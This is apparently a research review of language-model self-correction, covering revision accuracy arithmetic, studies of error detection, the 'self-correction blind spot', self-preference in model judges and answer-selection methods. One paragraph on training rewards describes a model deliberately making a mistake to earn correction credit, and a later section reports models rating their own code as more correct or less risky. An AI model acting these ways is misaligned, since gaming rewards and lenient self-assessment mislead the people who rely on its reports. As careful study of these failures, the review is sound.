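Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, then rejects 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. It replaces each rejected answer with a new one, which is right 30% of the time if the first was wrong and 60% of the time if the first was right. Revision then corrects a fraction u = 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction d = 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 of the right ones. The change in accuracy is 0.1 × 0.24 − 0.9 × 0.04 = −0.012, a loss of 1.2 points, even though 89% of the validator's verdicts are correct.

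More rounds don't help a model with these rates. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives the accuracy after t rounds as

Acc_t = Upp − α^t × (Upp − Acc_0)

where Acc_0 is the accuracy of the first answers and Upp the level that accuracy approaches. If u and d stay the same in every round, Upp is u / (u + d) and α is 1 − u − d. With the rates above, accuracy drifts from 90% towards 0.24 / 0.28 ≈ 86%.

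### Early gains and the answer key

Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine in 2023. Its average gain across tasks was 20%, according to *Beyond Output Critique*, but its gains on mathematics were modest even with external signals.

Later that year, Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some reported gains from revision depended on an answer key. If a program checks each answer against the key and the model revises only the wrong ones, revision can't make a right answer wrong. This method isn't useful in practice, because anyone with the key already has the answers.

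Reitich reanalyses their figures for GPT-4 on 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. GPT-4 got 191 right at first. When the answer key was used to protect its right answers from revision, its score rose to 195, so it must have corrected exactly four of its nine errors. Without the key, its score fell to 183. The published totals don't show how many errors it corrected in that case. It could have corrected anywhere from none to all nine, which means it changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones.

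Kamoi and colleagues (2024) argued in a survey that researchers had overstated the benefits of self-correction because they used impractical set-ups and unfair evaluations. A comparison is unfair, for example, if the model gets a weak prompt for its first answer and a better one for the revision.

Low first scores are therefore suspect. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested several correction methods on about 100 questions per dataset in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* On average across models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options, from 18.6% to 40.7%. Random guessing would score 25%, so something other than a lack of knowledge probably lowered the first score. On GSM8K, where the first answers averaged 86.5%, Self-Refine added only 5.3 points. Reflexion, in which a model writes down reflections on its earlier attempts, reduced GSM8K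 accuracy by 18.8 points when it had no outside tools.

### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Revision should work best when a model can check an answer without solving the problem again. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* Their clearest case is SAT, a type of puzzle in which true-or-false values must satisfy a list of conditions. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning task, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert academic knowledge.

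| Accuracy before → after revision, % | SAT | BBEH, open | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
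| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro on SAT and BBEH and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.)

Every model improved on SAT. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.62% to 64.96% because it corrected half of its wrong answers and changed only 6% of its right answers to wrong ones. A right answer satisfies every condition, so a model that checks the conditions one by one finds no reason to change it.

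Harmful revisions are more common on multiple-choice questions from BBEH. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Since only 35% of its first answers were right, it corrected 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones.

The gains on BBEH are hard to attribute to revision alone. The first prompt required a short answer in a fixed format, while the revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reasoning that the model could have done the first time. The SAT prompts differ in a similar way, because only the second requires the model to check every condition.

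The comparison on HLE is fairer because the first prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. But four of the five models started at 16.5% or below, and fresh random guesses would score 20% on five-option questions. Mistral Large changed 63% of its few right answers to wrong ones, and Claude Haiku changed 77%, so these models' revisions were hardly selective.

To find out which tasks benefit from revision, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the 23 BBEH tasks on how easy their answers are to verify and how much reasoning they need. The average gain from revision correlated with both ratings, at 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning. Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on logic puzzles that need a lot of reasoning and fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations, which scored low on both. The correlation with reasoning would be expected if the second prompt helped mainly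 by getting the model to reason. The correlation with verifiability is harder to explain this way, because the two ratings were only weakly related.

Word games have less clear-cut answers. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini Pro replaced 38% of its clues, and its average score rose from 1.89 to 2.07. In Wordle, Mistral Large never changed a guess, but its score still differed slightly between the two conditions (0.018 and 0.003), so small differences can arise without revision.

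### Revising compared with answering again

A model's second answer may differ from its first only because answers are sampled at random. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared revised answers with fresh ones that the same model gave without seeing its first attempt. The study repeated each test ten times with five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

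In one task, the models chose which of four lines of reasoning best explained a given answer to a mathematics question. Revised and fresh answers were about equally accurate for four of the models, while Claude's revised answers were slightly worse (80.9% against 82.9%). On questions about the order of events, Claude's revised answers were slightly better (54.8% against 53.0%), and the other models again showed no significant difference. The paper's text reports no significant gain on any task, but its table contains this one. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, also got slightly worse between their first and second answers on the reasoning task, with GPT-5.2 falling from 84.2% to 83.1%.

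All five models were worse at guessing a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review after they revised their answers. Part of this decline came from the prompt, which presented the first rating as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. With a neutral prompt that asked for changes only in response to a specific error, the models revised less often and the decline was smaller. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often miss errors in their own text that they correct in someone else's, so the apparent author can by itself affect revision.

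People who followed the same procedure improved on all three tasks. On the reasoning task, their average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. But Tao and colleagues compared revised answers with fresh ones only for the models, so practice could explain part of the human improvement.

The paper's claim that revision can't reduce a model's uncertainty about the right answer without outside information seems too strong. A first answer gives the model no new information about the world, but checking it can reveal something the model had not yet worked out. GPT-4 needed no outside information to reject 13 as a factor of 9677 after claiming that it was one. The improvement on SAT is an even clearer counterexample, because the formula already contains everything needed to find a solution.

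### Detecting, locating and correcting errors

A revision can fail because the model doesn't notice an error, can't find where it is, or can't correct it. Tyen and colleagues (2024) gave one diagnosis in the title of their paper, *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location*. Later experiments suggest that models often have trouble correcting errors too.

Yes-or-no questions isolate a model's ability to detect its errors, because changing a wrong answer always makes it right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Llama-3.1-70B changed 35% of its wrong answers and only 5.4% of its right ones, so it clearly had some ability to tell them apart. But because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones, it made 159 right answers wrong and 122 wrong answers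 right. To offset the 159 new errors, it would have had to correct 46% of its original ones.

This result was common across the study's 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Zhang also gave 11 models five different revision prompts on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, and prompts that pushed the models to change their answers increased new errors more than they increased corrections.

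A program can avoid some harmful revisions by revising only selected answers. Zhang trained classifiers to predict whether a revision would help, using information from the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision produced none of this gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't show in every case that the test questions were separate from those used to develop the classifier.

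When a question has more than two options, a model can notice its error and still not find the right answer. On the reasoning task with four options, the models that Tao and colleagues tested changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, yet their accuracy hardly changed. The researchers then told the models whether each answer was right, without revealing the correct option. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, GPT-4o 33%, and Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B 17% each. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would correct 33%. Mistral and Llama therefore did worse than guessing, either because they kept their first answer or because they switched to another tempting wrong one.

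Knowing the location of an error helps less than Tyen and colleagues' diagnosis suggests. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model corrected 16.9% of its wrong answers when told only that they were wrong, 19.1% when a separate detector marked the faulty paragraphs, and 19.9% when the detector marked the faulty words.

How a model uses an error's location may also matter. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models looked for the first wrong step in their reasoning and then wrote a new continuation from the text before it. They were more likely to reach the right answer if the text they kept contained no errors. This fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that mistakes in earlier text lead to more mistakes. The 2026 paper relies on the judgments of three models, rather than human labels, to determine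 where the errors were.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured error detection and correction separately on 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K. In a further test, Li gave the models their own guesses about where the error was.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Recognised as wrong, % | 56.7 | 81.5 | 10.1 |
| Corrected without a location, % | 16.7 | 26.8 | 29.1 |
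| Corrected with the model's own location, % | 26.7 | 15.5 | 12.8 |

The two weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors than DeepSeek did. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker models make more slips in arithmetic. The models themselves classified the errors, so the evidence for this explanation is weak. The difference itself is also uncertain, because DeepSeek corrected 5 of 30 errors (95% confidence interval 6% to 35%).

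Random slips could produce the same pattern. Suppose a weak model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 problems. It gets about 30 wrong, and a fresh attempt would solve 70% of those. A strong model that always solves 94 of the problems and never solves the other six would correct none of its errors by trying again.

Other results don't show that weaker models are generally better at correcting their own errors. DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate of the five models on the four-option reasoning task, also corrected the largest share of its errors there. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Gemini Pro corrected 25% of its errors and Mistral Large corrected 12%.

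In Li's table, Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 errors but recognised only 15 when asked separately, so most of the corrections can't have depended on that verdict. The model may have solved the problems again and got different results. GPT-3.5's high detection rate is weak evidence that it can tell right answers from wrong ones, because Li measured it only on wrong answers, where rejecting everything would score 100%.

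When given error locations, DeepSeek went from 5 corrections to 8, while the other two models corrected about half as many errors as before. This contradicts the paper's abstract, according to which locations hurt all three models. Li did not check whether the models had pointed to the right step, so the declines may show only that incorrect locations are harmful.

In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models much more help. They showed models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own faulty reasoning and the right answer. Each model then wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer and tried the question again. Accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average, even though the models retried only questions they had answered wrongly and so could not spoil a right answer. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains.

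Igitkhanian and Arakelyan conclude that models that fail when shown the right answer are unlikely to succeed without it. But the model sees only the question and the hint on its second attempt, so a useful hint has to do more than identify the error. A model may be able to identify its mistake but still fail to write a hint that helps without revealing the answer.

### Training models to revise

Training might make revision reliable if prompts alone don't. The methods Zhang reviews include SCoRe (Kumar et al., 2025), which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself over several turns, and S²R (Ma et al., 2025), which trains a model to verify its answers as well as correct them.

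It is difficult to choose a reward that teaches a model to revise its answers. Suppose a model earns 1 point if its second answer is right. It can earn that point by giving a right first answer and repeating it, so it may never learn to revise. A trainer could add 0.5 points for changing a wrong answer to a right one and deduct 0.5 for the reverse. But then a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1.5 points, while two right answers earn only 1, so the model would do best by deliberately making a mistake and then correcting it. Adding 1 point for a right first answer removes this incentive, because two right answers then earn 2 points.

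How often a model corrects itself is a poor measure of success. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) compares training methods on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Models trained with the paper's own methods corrected themselves less often than some others but had higher final accuracy.

Reasoning models can check and change an answer before they give it, so a separate revision may have less to fix. The evidence for this is indirect. In *Beyond Output Critique*, one round of Self-Refine lowered average accuracy across five tasks from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. In *RefineBench* (2025), which covers 1,000 problems in 11 fields, most models, including reasoning models, gained little from five rounds of revision on their own but improved substantially with feedback. The reasoning models kept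 returning to aspects they had already addressed.

A model may gain little from revision because it can't detect its remaining errors, or can detect them but not correct them, so a small gain doesn't prove that it has already checked its work. Some reasoning models do benefit from a second attempt. Tie and colleagues found considerable improvements for QwQ-32B on most datasets. In Zhang's study, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs corrected 48% of its errors on GSM8K and changed 4% of its right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 6.5 points.

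Limits on reasoning length complicate such comparisons. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 1,024 tokens for reasoning on each GSM8K problem, and it ran out in 650 of 1,319 first attempts. A second attempt gives the model more tokens for reasoning, so an improvement could come from finishing the original work rather than from finding a mistake in it. The model did not improve overall, because its second attempts corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 correct answers wrong.

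## Errors a model misses in its own text but catches in another's

A model reviewing its own answer may miss an error that it would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Ken Tsui, 2025, revised 2026) tests this by placing the same wrong answer in two different parts of a conversation and comparing what models write next.

### One error in two places

Chat programs label each message with a role, such as "user" or "assistant", to separate a person's messages from the model's. In Tsui's internal condition, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1, and the assistant's message already contains "The answer is 3." The model has to continue this message as if it had written the beginning, and in Tsui's example it ends the message without correcting the error. In the external condition, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model's reply in the example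 corrects the answer to 2.

The self-correction blind spot compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's message) / P(right answer | error in the user's message)

If a model gets 80% right when the error is external and 28% when it is internal, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65. A value of 0 means the model is equally accurate in both cases, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own message.

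Tsui tested 14 open models without a reasoning step on three sets of errors. The first has 286 trivial questions, the second has 1,313 grade-school math solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and the third has 448 solutions with genuine mistakes by language models. These are the average results:

| Right final answers, % | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's message | Error in the model's message, followed by "Wait" |
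|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| Inserted mistakes | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Genuine mistakes | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% but varied widely across models. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own message and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

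These models could often have reached the right answer but did not, and it is less clear whether they failed because the error appeared to be their own. A message that ends in "The answer is 3." looks finished, so the model may be most likely to stop there. In the external condition, the model has to write a new message, and it gets credit for solving the problem again even if it never notices the error. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the role from the position in the conversation, and so attributes the effect to conversational role rather than authorship.

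### Prompts, training and internal states

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Because every text in the benchmark contains an error, the test can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer, which is common when models revise their work.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used to teach models to answer questions. In five widely used collections, the median example has no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large collections of text by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words.

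To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself. Most of the reduction came from handling internal errors better, but a small part came from handling external errors worse in two of the three sets. On the inserted mistakes, the model's accuracy rose from 2% to 36% when the error was internal and fell from 65% to 56% when it was external.

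Tsui also looked for the effect inside two models. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. Tsui recorded this list, h, at the last token of each error and averaged the difference between the two conditions over N errors:

d = (1/N) × Σ (h_internal − h_external)

The result, d, is the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of d at one layer moves the model's internal state toward the state that an error in the user's message would produce, without changing the text. Subtracting three times d raised the share of inserted mistakes in its own message that Llama-3.1-8B recovered from, from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random direction of the same size left the share at 1.9%. Subtracting d also helped Llama on the other two sets, although Tsui had calculated d only from the inserted mistakes.

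This is good evidence that information about roles affects whether a model corrects an error. It doesn't explain the whole blind spot, because Llama recovered from 65.2% of the same mistakes when they were in the user's message. With stronger steering, Llama sometimes started a new message before correcting the error, so the direction may partly encode the boundary between turns. "Wait" hardly moved the internal state along this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

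### Mistakes the models made themselves

The effect is much weaker for a model's own mistakes. Tsui collected mathematical and factual errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its errors in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. (The blind-spot formula is uninformative here, because the models had by definition corrected none of these errors in their own text.)

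Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models were capable of catching. But in some of the successes, the model may have reached the right answer by chance on a new attempt, without detecting its error.

Inserted errors make the effect look larger because they often occur in problems the model can solve. Suppose a model reliably solves 90 of 100 problems and can't solve the other ten. If a researcher inserts an error into each of the 100 solutions, the model can correct up to 90 of them, so where the error appears can make a large difference. The model's own errors are all in the ten problems it can't solve, and it will fail to correct those wherever they appear.

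A model's own errors may also be harder to recognise, because whatever made the wrong step likely when the model wrote it is still there when the model reads it. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on multiplication problems and small sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step.

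Afterwards, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of inserted sudoku errors but only 8% of errors made by another copy of the model that the researchers had trained only on correct solutions. For Gemma-3 on multiplication, the corresponding rates were 83% and 20%. Both kinds of error were part of the reasoning the model had to continue, so a difference in role can't explain the gap.

The inserted errors were realistic, in that the program that produced them could exactly reproduce more than 95% of a sample of real multiplication errors, given 10,000 tries for each. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the real multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, and it sometimes repeated the original mistake.

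Tests with inserted errors still show that a model can fail to use an ability it has, because the same model corrects the same text when it appears in a different position. They can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, and Tsui does not present the 64.5% figure as an estimate of that.

### Relabelling a model's thought

A different label can also make a model more likely to point out an error. Chen, Su and colleagues (*The Self-Correction Illusion*, June 2026) inserted wrong claims, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into models' thoughts and asked the models to audit their reasoning. In the other conditions, they also added an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 items in each. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the nine, judged whether each response explicitly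 rejected the claim. Llama-3.3-70B gave the same verdict on 92.5% of a sample of 200 responses.

At least one outside label significantly increased the rate of explicit rejection in 10 of the 12 settings. The largest increase in each of these settings ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine settings still had a significant result after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers used only items whose errors the model had failed to flag without an audit request, so the figures don't show how common the problem is.

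Extra controls with Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics help to explain the increase:

| How the wrong claim appears | Claim explicitly rejected, % |
|---|---|
| Once, in the model's thoughts | 16.7 |
| Twice, both times in its thoughts | 23.3 |
| Again, in plain brackets | 33.3 |
| Again, in a system message with a nonsense label | 30.0 |
| Again, in a system message labelled as memory | 70.0 |

Repetition alone had little effect. A system message with a nonsense label worked no better than plain brackets, so the word "memory" seems to matter more than the system role. Chen and colleagues suggest that models need something specific to refer to, as in "the memory says X", and call this addressability.

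Relabelling clearly affected how often the models flagged the wrong claim, but it changed their final answers much less. Without relabelling, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B gave right final answers to 77% and 70% of the mathematics problems, usually without mentioning the wrong claim. None of the labels changed these rates significantly. For Llama, the memory label raised explicit rejection from 0% to 86.7%, while right answers fell from 70.0% to 56.7%. With 30 items, a moderate change in accuracy could go undetected.

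Another test complicates this conclusion. On problems Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved, the model adopted a wrong claim in its final answer 83% of the time when the claim was in its own thoughts, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from an outside source. The 83% is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the model answered correctly 77% of the time even though the wrong claim was also in its thoughts. Differences in how the problems were selected may explain some of the discrepancy.

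Reasoning models generally showed smaller effects in both studies. DeepSeek-R1 rejected the wrong claim in every trial, with or without an outside label, and gpt-oss-20B rejected it in 76.7% of cases without one. Qwen3-30B, however, gained 30 points from the memory label. In Tsui's test, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own message with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. With reasoning off, adding "Wait" raised the figure to 79.3%.

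*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give the right answer after an error in their reasoning. That doesn't prove they detected the error, since a model can reach the right answer without relying on the faulty passage.

A practical response is to have the model review its work in a new session, where it receives the text as outside material. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this and predicts that it will avoid the blind spot, but does not measure the blind spot directly.

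### A proposed mathematical explanation

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, proposed that the blind spot depends on whether errors grow or fade as a model writes. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state, h, and follow it over T tokens:

J_t = ∂h_t / ∂h_(t−1)

F = the product of J_1, J_2, …, J_T

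The matrix J_t describes how a small change in the state at one token affects the state at the next, and F describes the effect over the whole text. The spectral radius, ρ, is the largest absolute value of F's eigenvalues, the factors by which F stretches or shrinks a disturbance in certain directions. According to their main theorem, a blind spot exists if and only if ρ is at least 1. A second theorem gives the condition for a word such as "Wait" to trigger a correction:

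κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Here κ measures how strongly the word changes the internal state.

The theorems assume that each J_t is bounded, that F's largest eigenvalue occurs only once, and that each state equals the previous one plus a smooth change. The last assumption is doubtful because in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, states build on each other this way from layer to layer, not from token to token.

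A more serious problem is that the proof represents an internal error as a disturbance in the state and an external error as text. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are text, so the proof explains a different contrast from the one Tsui tested.

The second theorem doesn't explain the blind spot either. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, and Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that it is then vacuous. They use a ρ of 0.95 to explain the effect of "Wait", but at that value their main theorem predicts no blind spot.

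Their experiments are also hard to interpret. They report a blind spot of 64.5% across four models under ordinary decoding, the same as Tsui's average for 14 models, but their separate figures for the four models average 35.7%. The theory is therefore a weak basis for explaining the blind spot.

### Self-preference

Models may also show self-preference, rating their own outputs more highly than texts of equal quality by other models or people. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles. Each model compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told the source. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

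In one experiment, two models judged the same pairs of summaries to test whether each favored its own. If both judges had the same standards, their probabilities of preferring their own summaries would add up to 1. If GPT-4 prefers its own summary with a probability of 0.7 and GPT-3.5 prefers its own with a probability of 0.5, the total is 1.2. The totals in the experiment were above 1, which indicated bias.

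Panickssery and colleagues also tested whether models favor their own text because they recognize it. When asked which summary it had written, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, self-preference rose in proportion to recognition. On one of the two datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also tended to prefer whichever summary carried their label, even when the labels were wrong. Llama 2 showed no clear effect on that dataset, and no model did on the other. The results suggest that recognition contributes to self-preference, but the researchers note that the correlation doesn't prove it.

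A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solutions to math problems over those of Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, 86.4% of the time, but over those of GPT-4o only 15.8% of the time. A judge that chose answers based only on correctness could produce a similar pattern.

Looking only at cases where the judge's own answer is worse doesn't solve the problem, because a model that can't solve a question may also be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They measured how often a judge votes for its own inferior answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question:

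excess = P(vote for its own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. The excess varied widely between models and datasets. Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers to MMLU questions with an average probability of 65.4%, and its excess was 23.3 points. For GPT-4 on one of the summary datasets from the 2024 study, the excess was −22.8 points, meaning it was harder on its own inferior summaries than on other models'.

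### Whether the two effects conflict

The blind spot and self-preference are compatible, because both make a model more lenient toward its own text. Tsui placed the same text in the model's own message or in a user's message, while Panickssery and colleagues compared different texts in the same prompt. Suppose a model would rate its own answer 8 out of 10 in its own message and 6 in a user's message, and would rate another model's equally good answer 5 in a user's message. It would be stricter about text in a user's message and still prefer its own answer. The effects would conflict only if the model judged a text more harshly because it appeared in its own message.

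In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) varied both where a text appeared and who actually wrote it. Ten models rated computer code and other actions, either in a new conversation or as a follow-up to their own message. They tended to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when it was in their own message.

The researchers measured the chance that GPT-5 rated a working solution above a faulty one when it had written the code itself. The chance was 99% when GPT-5 rated the code in a new conversation, 92% in a follow-up message, and 89% in the same message as the code. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, the figure stayed at 99% even if the code appeared in Claude's own message. So in this test, the position of the code mattered mainly when the model rating it had also written it.

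This result also addresses a weakness in Tsui's test. The models had to give a rating in every condition, so a tendency to end a message that looks finished can't explain the difference. Models were even more lenient toward code they had written themselves, which suggests that they respond to something in the text as well as to its position.

Telling a model who wrote the code usually changed its average rating by less than half a point out of 10. This seems to conflict with the result of swapping labels in the 2024 study, but a label may influence a choice between two similar summaries more than it influences a rating of a single piece of code.

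Khullar and colleagues varied the reasoning budget of Claude Sonnet 4 and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. In Tsui's test, however, reasoning models had little or no blind spot. A model may therefore learn to correct errors as it writes and still be too lenient when asked to rate the result.

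## Choosing among a model's own answers

A program can draw several answers to the same question and choose among them instead of revising one. Unlike revision, choosing can't make a right answer wrong, though it can miss a right answer that was among the options. It also tests a model's judgment more directly, because the validator doesn't have to write a better answer than the ones it rejects.

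### Four ways to choose

1. In rejection sampling, the program draws one answer and asks the validator for a verdict. It returns the answer if the validator accepts it. Otherwise it draws again, up to some limit.
2. In best-of-N selection, the program draws N answers, has the validator score each one, and returns the answer with the highest score.
3. In majority voting, also known as self-consistency, the program draws N answers, groups those with the same result, and returns the result of the largest group. It uses no verdicts.
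4. In verdict-weighted voting, the program also groups the answers, but it adds up the validator's scores within each group and returns the result with the highest total.

The methods can all disagree. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question seven times:

| Result | Validator's scores | Number of answers | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
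| 15 | 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting returns 12, verdict-weighted voting returns 15, and best-of-N selection returns 18. Rejection sampling with a threshold of 0.5 returns 15 or 18, depending on which the model draws first.

### What a filter gains

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the validator accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

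accuracy of accepted answers = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and the validator accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 46%. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the improvement, here 16 points, the verifier gain.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by t/f. In the example, t/f is 2, so the odds rise from 3:7 to 6:7. If a validator accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, t/f is 1 and filtering with it doesn't change the odds, even if it accepts 95% of the right answers.

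A filter needs enough answers to choose from. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance that a program returns a right answer if it draws N answers and picks at random among those the validator accepts:

P(right) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = pt and s = pt + (1 − p)f

Returning nothing counts as a failure. With the numbers above, the chance of returning a correct answer is 24% when the model generates one answer, 36% with two and 44% with four. Filtering a single answer is therefore worse than returning it unfiltered, which succeeds 30% of the time. Iyengar found the same effect on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, filtering lowered an agent's success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

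These formulas apply to a single question, or to questions that are all equally hard. Suppose a model always solves 30% of its questions and never solves the rest. The accepted answers are still 46% right, because the filter rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. But if the program has to answer every question, accuracy stays at 30% however many times it draws again. Verifier gain can therefore overstate the benefit of rejection sampling. Lu and colleagues found that it correlated well with the improvement after ten attempts, but the two can correlate without being equally large.

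*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) shows how much this matters. A small open model, OLMo-2-1B, wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K problems. Hou then selected answers using verdicts from a program with the answer key, after flipping some of the verdicts at random. The last column shows what the formula would predict if every problem were equally hard.

| How the answer is chosen | Right, % | Predicted, % |
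|---|---|---|
| At random | 20.9 | – |
| Majority vote | 45.5 | – |
| Correct verdicts | 77.2 | 99.9 |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1 | 70.4 |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7 | 38.1 |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1 | 20.9 |
| Verdicts on the answer's format only | 21.3 | – |

Selection gained much less than the formula predicts, probably because many problems had few or no right answers among the 32.

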